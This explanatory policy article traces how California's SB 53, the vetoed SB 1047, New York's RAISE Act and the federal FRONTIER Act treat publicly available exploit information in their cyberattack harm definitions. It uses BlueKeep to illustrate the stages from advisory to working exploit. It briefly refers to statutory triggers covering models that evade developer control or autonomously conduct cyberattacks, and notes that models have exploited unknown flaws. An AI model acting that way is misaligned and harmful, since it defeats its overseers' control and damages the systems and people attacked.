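# The public-information exclusion in frontier AI laws and its effect on cyberattack provisions

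## What the exclusion is and what counts as exploit knowledge

A public-information exclusion is a clause in a law on advanced AI models. It excludes from the law's definition of catastrophic harm any risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get that information elsewhere. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has such a clause. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, the clause covers output that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form", as long as people don't need a foundation model to get it. The statute defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, has a general purpose, and can be adapted to many different tasks. A developer therefore can't show that information is public by pointing to a rival company's chatbot.

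The clause is hard to apply to cyberattacks because security researchers and software companies publish a great deal about software flaws, mostly so that the people who run the software can fix them. Attackers read the same material. If a model helps someone break into a computer system through a publicly listed flaw, it is unclear how much of the risk the law still covers.

### What a frontier AI law requires

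SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these large developers must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it applies and how it responds when something goes wrong. The company chooses its own standards and methods but, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, it must then follow the framework. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

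Smaller frontier developers, like large ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Nearly all of these duties depend on the defined term "catastrophic risk". The framework is defined as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the assessments address the same risks, so a developer can omit any risk outside the definition from both. A few incident duties apply even when an incident falls outside the definition. For example, a developer must report a loss of control that kills or injures someone.

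New York and Illinois have since enacted laws broadly similar to California's (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In July 2026, two House members proposed a federal version, the FRONTIER Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California adopt state-set safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). These are only proposals, but if legislators attach such powers to the existing definition, much more will depend on what it leaves out.

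### How a harm definition is built

SB 53's definition first requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The incident must also involve the model doing something on a short list. The items on this list are the triggers, and SB 53 has three:

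- giving expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under the enacted text, a risk must meet both the damage threshold and one of the triggers. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the threshold alongside the triggers as though any one of them were enough. If a model launches a cyberattack on its own and the foreseeable damage is $100 million, the risk is outside the definition. A billion-dollar fraud that a person runs with a model's help is also outside it, because no trigger covers it.

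The weapons item is an assistance trigger, which applies when a model helps a person cause the harm. The cyberattack item (SB 53's "cyber trigger") is a conduct trigger, which applies when the model itself acts without meaningful human oversight. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, also covered a model's instructions to human attackers.

SB 53 excludes public information, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists the public-information exclusion among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. An exclusion matters only for risks that already meet the damage threshold and a trigger, so any cyber risk that the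 public-information exclusion removes is a very large one.

### The stages of exploit knowledge

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software's owner did not mean to allow. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. "Knowing how to exploit" a flaw can mean anything from understanding a textbook idea to having a finished attack, and much more information is public about textbook ideas than about finished attacks.

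**General technique.** Programmers keep making the same kinds of mistake, and each can be exploited in familiar ways. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there, overwriting whatever is next to it. Universities teach this, hacker magazines have explained it since the 1990s, and the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of such weaknesses. A person who understands the technique still has to find a program that contains the mistake, which can take an expert weeks or months if the software is well tested.

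A **vulnerability advisory** is a public notice about one flaw in a particular product. Vendors post advisories on their own websites, and many flaws also get a record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public dictionary started in 1999 and maintained by MITRE with US government sponsorship. Under the process described in NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, whoever found the flaw asks MITRE or an authorised organisation, such as a software vendor, for an identifier. The record must state the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code, and may also give the likely impact, the route of attack and the status of any fix.

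A published record typically appears within an hour in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST may then add a severity score, a list of affected products and labels on the links to other material, using only public sources. Since April 2026 it has added this detail only to priority entries, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database*. The priorities include flaws that attackers are known to be using and flaws in software that the federal government uses.

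A CVE record does not explain how to exploit a vulnerability, as the training company CyberDefenders' *Common Vulnerabilities & Exposures (CVE)* notes in defining the term. The links in a record sometimes lead to pages that do. Someone who has read only the record knows roughly what is wrong and in which product. To exploit the flaw, they still have to find the faulty code and work out what kind of input reaches it.

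A patch, the vendor's repair, often contains more information than the advisory. If the software is open source, the changed lines are in a public repository. For closed-source software, the vendor distributes only machine code, but a specialist can reverse engineer the change by comparing the old version with the new one. Most programmers can't do this well. Even someone who knows which lines changed may not know how to trigger the flaw from outside.

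A **proof of concept** is code showing that a flaw is real. Researchers post them on their blogs, on the code-sharing site GitHub and in archives such as the Exploit Database, which the security company OffSec maintains. Many only make the vulnerable program crash. Getting from a crash to control of the machine is often the hardest part of building a working exploit, because modern operating systems have defences against it and the code has to work on machines with different software versions and configurations.

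A **working exploit** is code that reliably uses the flaw against real machines. The best-known public collection is in Metasploit, an open-source framework that the company Rapid7 maintains for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems. Someone with modest training can run a good Metasploit module without understanding the flaw it uses. Many other working exploits are not public. Intelligence agencies and criminal groups keep their own, and brokers buy and sell them.

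**An attack fitted to one target.** Attackers don't normally publish such an attack in advance. To attack a particular hospital or power company, they need to learn which of its machines run the vulnerable version, how to reach those machines, how to avoid notice and what to do once inside. Most of that knowledge is about the victim rather than the flaw. Worms are a partial exception because they copy themselves to any vulnerable machine they find, so their authors need not study each victim. Either way, the damage that SB 53's threshold measures occurs only when a person or a model carries out an attack, whereas public information is most extensive about several stages earlier.

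### N-days and zero-days

Flaws don't always pass through these stages in order. An attacker may find a flaw, write a working exploit and use it before the vendor knows about the flaw. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day, because the vendor has had zero days to repair it. A publicly disclosed flaw is an n-day, where n is the number of days since disclosure. N-days remain dangerous because many organisations install patches late or never.

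The distinction matters for the exclusion because an n-day has at least an advisory, and perhaps a patch and a proof of concept, that a developer could cite as a public source, while a zero-day has only the general technique. This already matters in practice for AI models. Singer and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, that models have found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities. A zero-day can also become an n-day overnight, so a model's account of a flaw might match nothing public one day and closely resemble a vendor's advisory the next.

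### One flaw through the stages

BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708), a flaw in the remote-access service of older versions of Microsoft Windows, shows the stages unusually clearly because they were spread over about six months. An attacker could exploit it over the internet without a password, and security agencies feared that someone would write a worm that used it.

| Date in 2019 | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
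| 14 May | Microsoft published a notice and repairs, even for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting | Advisory and patch |
| Late May to early June | Researchers posted code that crashed unpatched machines | Proof of concept |
| Late July | The security company Immunity added an exploit to a testing tool that it sold | Working exploit, for paying customers |
| 6 September | Rapid7 released a free Metasploit module | Working exploit, free to all |
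| Early November | Researchers reported that attackers were using the flaw to install cryptocurrency-mining software | Attacks |

The free exploit came out almost four months after the advisory, even though many capable people were interested in the flaw. Several security companies said within weeks that they had working exploits but withheld them to avoid helping attackers, so the knowledge existed well before the public had it. Whether the exploit in Immunity's product was "publicly accessible" is debatable, since anyone willing to pay could apply for the product. The first version of the Metasploit module still left work for the attacker, who had to enter details of the target machine by hand and would crash the machine with a wrong entry.

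Suppose an AI model had written a reliable BlueKeep exploit for a user in June 2019. The advisory, the patch and the crash code were online, but the exploit was not in any public source. By October, the same output would have matched an exploit that anyone could download.

The practical value of the model's help would also have changed over those months. Counterfactual uplift is the difference a model makes to an attacker's success, speed or cost, compared with the same attacker working without it. The baseline is the tools and information that an evaluator assumes the attacker has without the model.

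Uplift and public availability often go together, but not always. A beginner might gain a lot from a model that finds, explains and adapts a public exploit, while an expert might gain almost nothing from one that writes an unpublished exploit. SB 53 words its exclusion in terms of availability but does not define "substantially similar." In the BlueKeep case, a developer could have argued in June that the public already had the substance of the exploit, and a regulator could have replied that it had only the ingredients. They would have been disagreeing about the stage at which a model's help stops being public information.

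## How the wording changed from SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

SB 53's exclusion is a revised version of a clause from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before the final version of 3 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The spring drafts had no public-information exclusion in their definition of harm. They compared an attacker who had the model with one who did not. The same set of amendments removed that comparison and added the first exclusion.

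### The comparison test of spring 2024

In the 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer's main duties depended on whether a model had a "hazardous capability". A model had one if someone could use it to enable any of four harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or one that developers could expect to perform as well as such a model.

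One of the four harms was at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose loss would debilitate security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. The cyberattack item covered both a model that helped a human attacker and a model that attacked on its own, because it did not specify who had to carry out the attack. A separate item covered $500 million of damage from a model that autonomously did something that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it. *SB 1047* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the same test in the bill's 20 March version.

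Under this test, public information mattered only insofar as it changed what an attacker could do without the model. In the BlueKeep case, an attacker in June 2019 would already have had the advisory, the patch and the crash code. The developer would still have had to consider how much harder a $500 million attack would be without the model. If a skilled person needed weeks to turn the crash code into a working exploit and the model needed an hour, the model might well have met the test. Once Rapid7 released its free module in September, the same model would have added much less. The test did not require anyone to decide whether the model's output resembled a particular public document.

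The test was demanding because developers had to apply it before training began. To avoid the bill's heavier duties, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. The developer also had to account for capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model, and certify the conclusion under penalty of perjury.

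By 5 June, legislators had slightly changed the comparison, so that the harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". A developer could claim that exemption by giving reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability. The hypothetical attacker in the "without" case could therefore also use exempt large models.

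### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The comparison was removed from the bill on 20 June 2024. Two days earlier, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had considered a marked-up text, which appears at the end of its *SB 1047* (2024). The markup strikes out the definition of "hazardous capability". "Critical harm", which had only been a label for the harms listed in that definition, became the main definition and covered any listed harm "caused or enabled by" a covered model or a derivative of one.

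The same markup contains the first public-information exclusion. It excluded any harm from a covered model's output if the information in that output was "otherwise publicly accessible". The clause did not specify who had to have access to the information or where it had to come from. Read literally, it would have let a developer claim the exclusion by citing a paper that only specialists could find, or the output of a rival's model. The committee's numbered summary of the definition lists the four harms but omits the exclusion.

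The bill's April text required a developer to estimate how difficult an attack would be, whereas the June text required it to check whether the information was available elsewhere. A model that saved an attacker months of work on public material would probably have failed the April test. Under the June wording, its developer could have argued that everything the model had told the attacker was public.

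The cyber item was still broad in June, covering mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage "resulting from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", again without specifying what the model had to do. Legislators added the "precise instructions" wording between then and 22 August, the date of the last amendment. The most likely date is 3 July, because the sponsors' overview of the mid-August amendments mentions no change to the cyber item.

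Legislators may have made that change in two steps. The undated *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which describes an August version of the bill, lists the cyber item as $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, with a model "providing precise instructions" for them. It does not mention a model carrying out the attack itself. The final text does, so the last amendment may have added the words "conducting, or".

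### The August exclusion and the veto

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with further changes on 15 August, by 11 votes to 3 according to FastDemocracy (2024), and the amended text followed on 19 August. The changes added the phrase "ordinary person" to the exclusion. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin presented the phrase as clarifying that the exclusion would not cover information accessible only to people with highly specialised skills. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations.

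In the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the cyber item required mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The model had to cause this harm by "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," the attacks, so the item had both a conduct trigger and an assistance trigger. The word "precise" made the assistance trigger narrower than it had been in June, since a general explanation of buffer overflows would hardly count as precise instructions for attacking a power grid.

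The definition also had a catch-all item for "other grave harms" of comparable severity. That item might have covered a ruinous cyberattack on companies outside critical infrastructure, which the cyber item did not cover.

The public-information exclusion now applied to harms from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. The definition also gained two other exclusions. One applied to harms from a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm. The other applied to harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. The definition as a whole now required that a model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm, whereas the June text required only that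 it had "caused or enabled" the harm.

The limit on sources was narrower than it looks because it applied only to covered models. By then, a covered model had to have cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, or be an expensively fine-tuned version of such a model (one trained further on new data). A developer could therefore still have pointed to a small, freely available chatbot as a public source.

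The definition of derivatives also had a gap. It included unmodified copies of a covered model, but it included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less was not a derivative. If a hobbyist had fine-tuned a large model with published weights and put the result online, another developer could have claimed the hobbyist's copy as a public source. A court might have ruled that the copy was still a covered model because of its original training.

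The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the final text the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that he stressed concerns about which models the bill covered in his veto message, so the veto is poor evidence of his view of the exclusion.

### SB 53 and the amendments of September 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier AI policy, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's office cited the report's growing evidence of severe harms, including "AI-enabled hacking", in a statement reproduced in a legislative analysis of SB 53. The cyber part of SB 53 still became narrower over the following months.

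In the summer of 2025, SB 53 defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage from an incident involving a "dangerous capability". A second definition listed those capabilities, which included conducting a cyberattack or assisting in one. The cyberattack provision therefore covered a model that helped someone attack a hospital network, if the foreseeable damage was large enough. The text did not require expert assistance or precise instructions.

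The amendments of 5 September 2025 removed "dangerous capability" as a separate term and moved its contents into the definition of catastrophic risk. They limited the cyber trigger to a cyberattack that the model itself carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so helping someone else carry out a cyberattack no longer counted. They also added the public-information exclusion.

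The first two changes affect how to read the third, because by the time SB 53 gained an exclusion for information that a model outputs, its cyber trigger no longer covered a model that merely gives information to a human attacker. The exclusion had an obvious use in SB 1047, which also had a trigger for "precise instructions".

The Assembly committee's analysis attributes the exclusion to opponents' concerns but does not identify which opponents asked for the clause, or whether the same people asked for the narrower cyber trigger. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

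Some of the changes from SB 1047's wording broaden the exclusion, and others narrow it. SB 53 omits "ordinary person" and "reasonably", so a developer has a stronger argument that obscure or highly technical material counts as public. Critics of the clause emphasise this change. But SB 53 also requires the information to be public "in a substantially similar form", which SB 1047 did not. A developer also can't rely on any foundation model as the public source, however small or cheap the model is, whereas SB 1047 ruled out only covered models and their derivatives.

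SB 53 also changed other parts of the definition. It covers cyberattacks on any target, not just critical infrastructure, but it doubles the damage threshold to $1 billion and has no catch-all item. SB 1047's item on autonomous crime applied to a model acting with "limited" human oversight, while SB 53 sets a stricter standard of "no meaningful" oversight. The SB 1047 item also extended to soliciting or aiding a crime, whereas SB 53 names only four crimes alongside cyberattacks.

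The exclusion also matters less in SB 53. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a risk that fell within the exclusion could not have blocked a release. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what a developer must assess, write down and report.

### The state laws and bills that followed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California settled the wording of its own law. That text had no public-information exclusion. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and did not list cyberattacks separately. A cyberattack could qualify only as a crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention.

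The 2025 text limited developers' responsibility through causation instead. If a human had intervened and inflicted the harm, the developer's activities counted as a cause only where three conditions were met:

- the activities were a substantial factor in the harm;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them;
- different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

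Under that rule, evidence that an exploit was already public would have been relevant to whether the model was a substantial factor, but it would not have decided the matter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The 2026 amendments brought the act close to SB 53 and added California's exclusion before the original text had taken effect.

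Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, also from 2026, differs from California's law in one word. California accepts a public source other than "a foundation model", which covers every model of that type, while Connecticut accepts one other than "the foundation model". Connecticut's wording most naturally refers to the particular model whose output is in question, so another company's model may count as a public source.

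The table shows the effect for specific sources, assuming that each one offers the public the same information as the model being assessed.

| Source of the information | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's website or a public exploit archive | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A specialised program that uses AI only to scan code | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Another company's small general-purpose chatbot | Counts | Does not count | May count |
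| Another company's frontier model | Does not count | Does not count | May count |
| The model under assessment | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

If Connecticut's wording does admit other models, the exclusion will cover more as companies release more models. The first company to release a model that can write a certain kind of exploit could not use the clause, but a later company could use it by citing the first company's model. A court might not accept that result, since legislators could have meant "the" as a loose reference to foundation models in general.

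California's stricter wording has another loophole. It depends on where the public can get the information, not on how it got there. If a user asks a chatbot for an exploit and posts the answer on GitHub, the public can then get the exploit from a website, which on a literal reading is a source other than a foundation model. SB 1047's final text had the same loophole.

Illinois's law, SB 315, is broadly similar to California's SB 53, but it may still treat public information differently, because Connecticut's law shows how much can depend on a single word. Michigan legislators introduced HB 4668 in June 2025, more than two months before SB 53 gained its exclusion, so they cannot have copied the clause from SB 53. Massachusetts has a Senate text on the same subject.

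### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, brings back an assistance trigger for cyber harm, which California had removed in September 2025. The trigger covers help with a "cyber weapon" only if the weapon is "not publicly available". The bill also repeats California's public-information exclusion, so a developer could rely on public information to argue both that the trigger does not apply and that the harm is excluded.

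The two tests use different words, and American courts usually presume that different words in one statute have different meanings. They also try not to read one clause in a way that leaves another without effect. The obvious difference is in which sources count. If the public could get a certain attack tool only by asking a rival's chatbot, a developer could not cite the chatbot under California's clause, because such a chatbot is a foundation model. The phrase "not publicly available" has no such limit of its own, so the developer could argue that the tool was available and that the trigger had never applied. If a court accepted that argument, the bill's repetition of California's rule on sources would have little effect on cases involving cyber weapons.

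The term "cyber weapon" is also new. The earlier texts referred to a cyberattack, which is an act by a person or a model. A weapon is a thing that someone can possess, copy and publish, so it is easier to ask whether the public already has it. The term fits a working exploit better than it fits the knowledge of a specific victim's network that an attacker also needs.

The next table lists the main texts in order. "No test" means coverage under that text did not depend on whether information was public.

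| Measure and status | Cyber trigger | Exclusion | Who must be able to reach the information | Which sources count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 8 April 2024; early draft | $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | None; harm must be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model | No test | No test |
| SB 1047, 20 June 2024; later draft | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage from such attacks | Information "otherwise publicly accessible" | Not specified | Any |
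| SB 1047, final text; vetoed 29 September 2024 | The same damage, from a model conducting the attacks or giving "precise instructions" | Information "reasonably publicly accessible" | "An ordinary person" | Any except covered models and their derivatives |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text; signed December 2025, since amended | No separate item; a crime by a model with no meaningful human intervention | None | No test | No test |
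| SB 53; in force since 1 January 2026 | A cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight | Information public "in a substantially similar form" | Not specified | Any except foundation models |
| RAISE Act, 2026 text; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Close to SB 53 | California's | Not specified | Any except foundation models |
| FRONTIER Act; introduced July 2026 | Includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is "not publicly available" | California's | Not specified | Any except foundation models, under the exclusion |

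As of December 2026, SB 53 is the only text in the table that is in force. New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless it passes both the House and the Senate before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. Michigan bills that have not passed will also lapse when the state's two-year session closes at the end of December.

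## The case for excluding public information

The people who wrote and supported these laws have published few reasons for the exclusion. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives the clearest one, saying that the bill's definition of critical harm "only includes marginal risks, not bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable". A marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it.

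Other supporters were less specific. Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, presented the August 2024 amendments as a response to concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers. On 1 July 2024, eleven days after the first version of the clause entered the bill, Senator Wiener wrote to two of the bill's best-known critics, the investment firms Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. In that letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he called the bill "focused, narrow, and light touch" but did not mention the clause. His statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 does not mention it either.

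The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* includes the FRONTIER Act's two limits on public information but also gives no reason for them. It applies the first limit to the model's assistance, which must be "not otherwise publicly available", rather than to the weapon. Under that wording, a model that helped someone adapt a published attack tool could still meet the trigger if nobody had published that kind of help.

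Supporters can still make a substantial case for the exclusion, based on four reasons. The sponsors of SB 1047 spelled out only one, that a developer should answer only for what its model adds. The other three draw on the sponsors' examples, their opponents' complaints and research on the misuse of AI models.

### Responsibility for what a model adds

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes that California already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. That responsibility is limited to harm they cause, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* expects judges to ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the attacker would not have caused the harm without it. In Calvin's example, someone modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model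 from scratch, the original developer did not materially enable the harm.

The same reasoning applies to public information. If an attacker copies an exploit from a chatbot when a web search would have found the identical code, the chatbot's developer has made almost no difference.

In August 2024, two months after the first public-information clause, legislators added a separate exclusion to SB 1047 for harms that the developer had not caused or materially enabled. The older clause was still useful because a developer could apply it before release. A developer can check whether an exploit is in a public archive, but cannot know in advance what a future attacker would have managed alone. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had complained in the spring of 2024 that the bill made developers guard against "every conceivable harm", including harm by third parties, and the public-information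 clause partly answered that complaint.

This predictability would matter more to developers under the FRONTIER Act than under California's law. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a developer that violated a suspension order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The definition of catastrophic risk would therefore limit the Secretary's power to take a model off the market.

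### The marginal-risk framework

The best-known account of marginal risk comes from a debate about open models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or modify a copy. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models or existing technology such as web search. The paper's 25 authors included academics and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, companies that release or host open models.

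The sponsors of SB 1047 used the same term, but the paper's influence on the bill is hard to establish. Wiener introduced the bill 20 days before the paper's date, and a policy brief by some of the same researchers had already recommended the idea, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

The framework has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues worked through them for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software:

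1. **Identify the threat.** An analyst states the kind of misuse, who would do it and what resources they have. Here the attackers range from individual hackers to groups backed by states.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had Metasploit and fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it fail. They also had a built-in advantage, because an attacker needs one usable flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them.
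3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and arrange their protections in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with open models.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular fuzzing tool, and Google had used them to explain what malicious files do.
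6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers.

The paper concluded that the marginal risk of open models for this use was low at the time. It did not extend the finding to all cyberattacks, and it named malware creation as a separate risk that needed its own analysis. It also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete.

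The finding is from February 2024, and models have since found and exploited previously unknown flaws, so the paper's conclusion on cybersecurity is weak support for an exclusion in 2026. This doesn't discredit the framework, because the paper anticipated that analysts would repeat the exercise as models improved.

The framework also supports the exclusion less directly than their shared vocabulary suggests, because the framework compares the risk with and without a model, whereas the exclusion compares a model's output with public sources. The paper's other worked example is sexual images made of people without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, and face-swapping tools were already popular, but Kapoor and colleagues still found considerable marginal risk from open models, partly because the models made the task much easier for people without expertise. By the same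 reasoning, a model that makes public exploit material much easier to use adds risk even if it reveals nothing new. The spring version of SB 1047 tested whether a harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model, which was closer to the framework than the exclusion that replaced it.

### Disputes over the baseline

Later writers mostly accepted the idea of marginal risk but disagreed about the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring added risk for cyberattacks because they were a problem before AI. It calls for measuring the increase in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The paper also warns that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems.

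The choice of baseline can greatly change how large the increase in risk appears. Suppose each new model makes a certain attack 10 percent more likely than the last one did. Every developer can report a small increase over what was already available, but after five models the attack is 61 percent more likely than at the start. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

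*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparing a model with internet searches but calls comparing it with every available model inappropriate, because some widely available models already lack adequate safeguards. Companies have made such comparisons. Microsoft's safety framework, for example, considers what a model adds to available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this wording because it makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

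*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, called marginal risk "a sensible approach" in general but objected to policies that let a company weaken its protections once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. It argued that a company can easily misjudge a competitor's model, and that one careless release could lead many companies to lower their standards at once. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejected the concept more broadly as an excuse for taking unacceptable risks.

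California's exclusion avoids much of this problem because a developer can't cite another foundation model as the public source. Its baseline is therefore close to the information that would be available without general-purpose AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts similarly, by estimating the risk from attackers who get no significant benefit from AI. Connecticut's wording is more exposed to the criticism because it may let a developer cite a rival's model.

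Agreement on the concept has not led to consistent practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that organisations have no shared baseline. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and other models.

### One copy among many

Removing one copy of public information usually prevents little harm. By October 2019, anyone could download the BlueKeep exploit from Rapid7 for free. If a chatbot had refused to reproduce it, an attacker who knew what to look for would have lost only a few minutes. The developer would have spent money on filters, which would probably have blocked some harmless requests too.

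Supporters of the exclusion can reasonably say that a law about catastrophic harm should have developers concentrate on what attackers can't already get. Companies have a limited number of people who can test models for dangerous abilities, and time spent on downloadable exploits leaves less time for new ones.

The argument for excluding public information is strongest for a finished exploit that is easy to find and run. It is weaker if the public copy is obscure or incomplete, or if the attacker would not have known to search for it. The argument also applies better to a law that requires developers to block information than to SB 53, which mainly requires them to assess and report risks. A developer does not have to block public exploits to report that its model makes them easier to use.

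### Content that search engines and textbooks already carry

Publishers and search engines provide much of the same information as AI models, but have no duties under these laws. Without an exclusion, a model repeating a passage from a security textbook could count towards its developer's catastrophic risk. This difference in treatment is even harder to justify for chatbots that search the web, since they often summarise a page and link to it in the same answer.

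Y Combinator had raised a related worry, that SB 1047 might apply to Google's search algorithm. Wiener replied that the thresholds for computing power and training cost kept ordinary software out. His reply addressed which programs the bill covered, but a developer that trains a very large model still needs to know how the law treats the model's outputs, which is what the exclusion addresses.

However, the danger of overreach is easy to exaggerate. Even without an exclusion, repeating a textbook's chapter on buffer overflows would rarely create a material risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53's cyber trigger also doesn't cover explaining an attack to a person. The exclusion matters more where a law covers assistance, as the FRONTIER Act would.

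### Material that defenders need

Administrators use vendors' advisories to find vulnerable machines, teachers use old exploits in class, and penetration testers run the same code as criminals. If developers treated all this material as dangerous, they might train their models to refuse questions from the people who fix vulnerable machines.

A developer often can't tell attackers from defenders. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that using a closed model to find vulnerabilities is not necessarily misuse, so even a company that monitors its users has to separate legitimate searches from malicious ones. They also expected automated analysis to help defenders more than attackers because defenders have better access to their own systems.

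Defenders' needs justify caution in restricting cybersecurity help, but they do little to justify drawing the line at publication. A penetration tester may need an unpublished exploit, and a vendor may want a model to find a flaw before anyone else does. The exclusion doesn't exempt either output, because neither is public. A rule designed mainly for defenders would depend on who was asking and what they were authorised to test, rather than on whether the answer was online.

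### The older rule for exports

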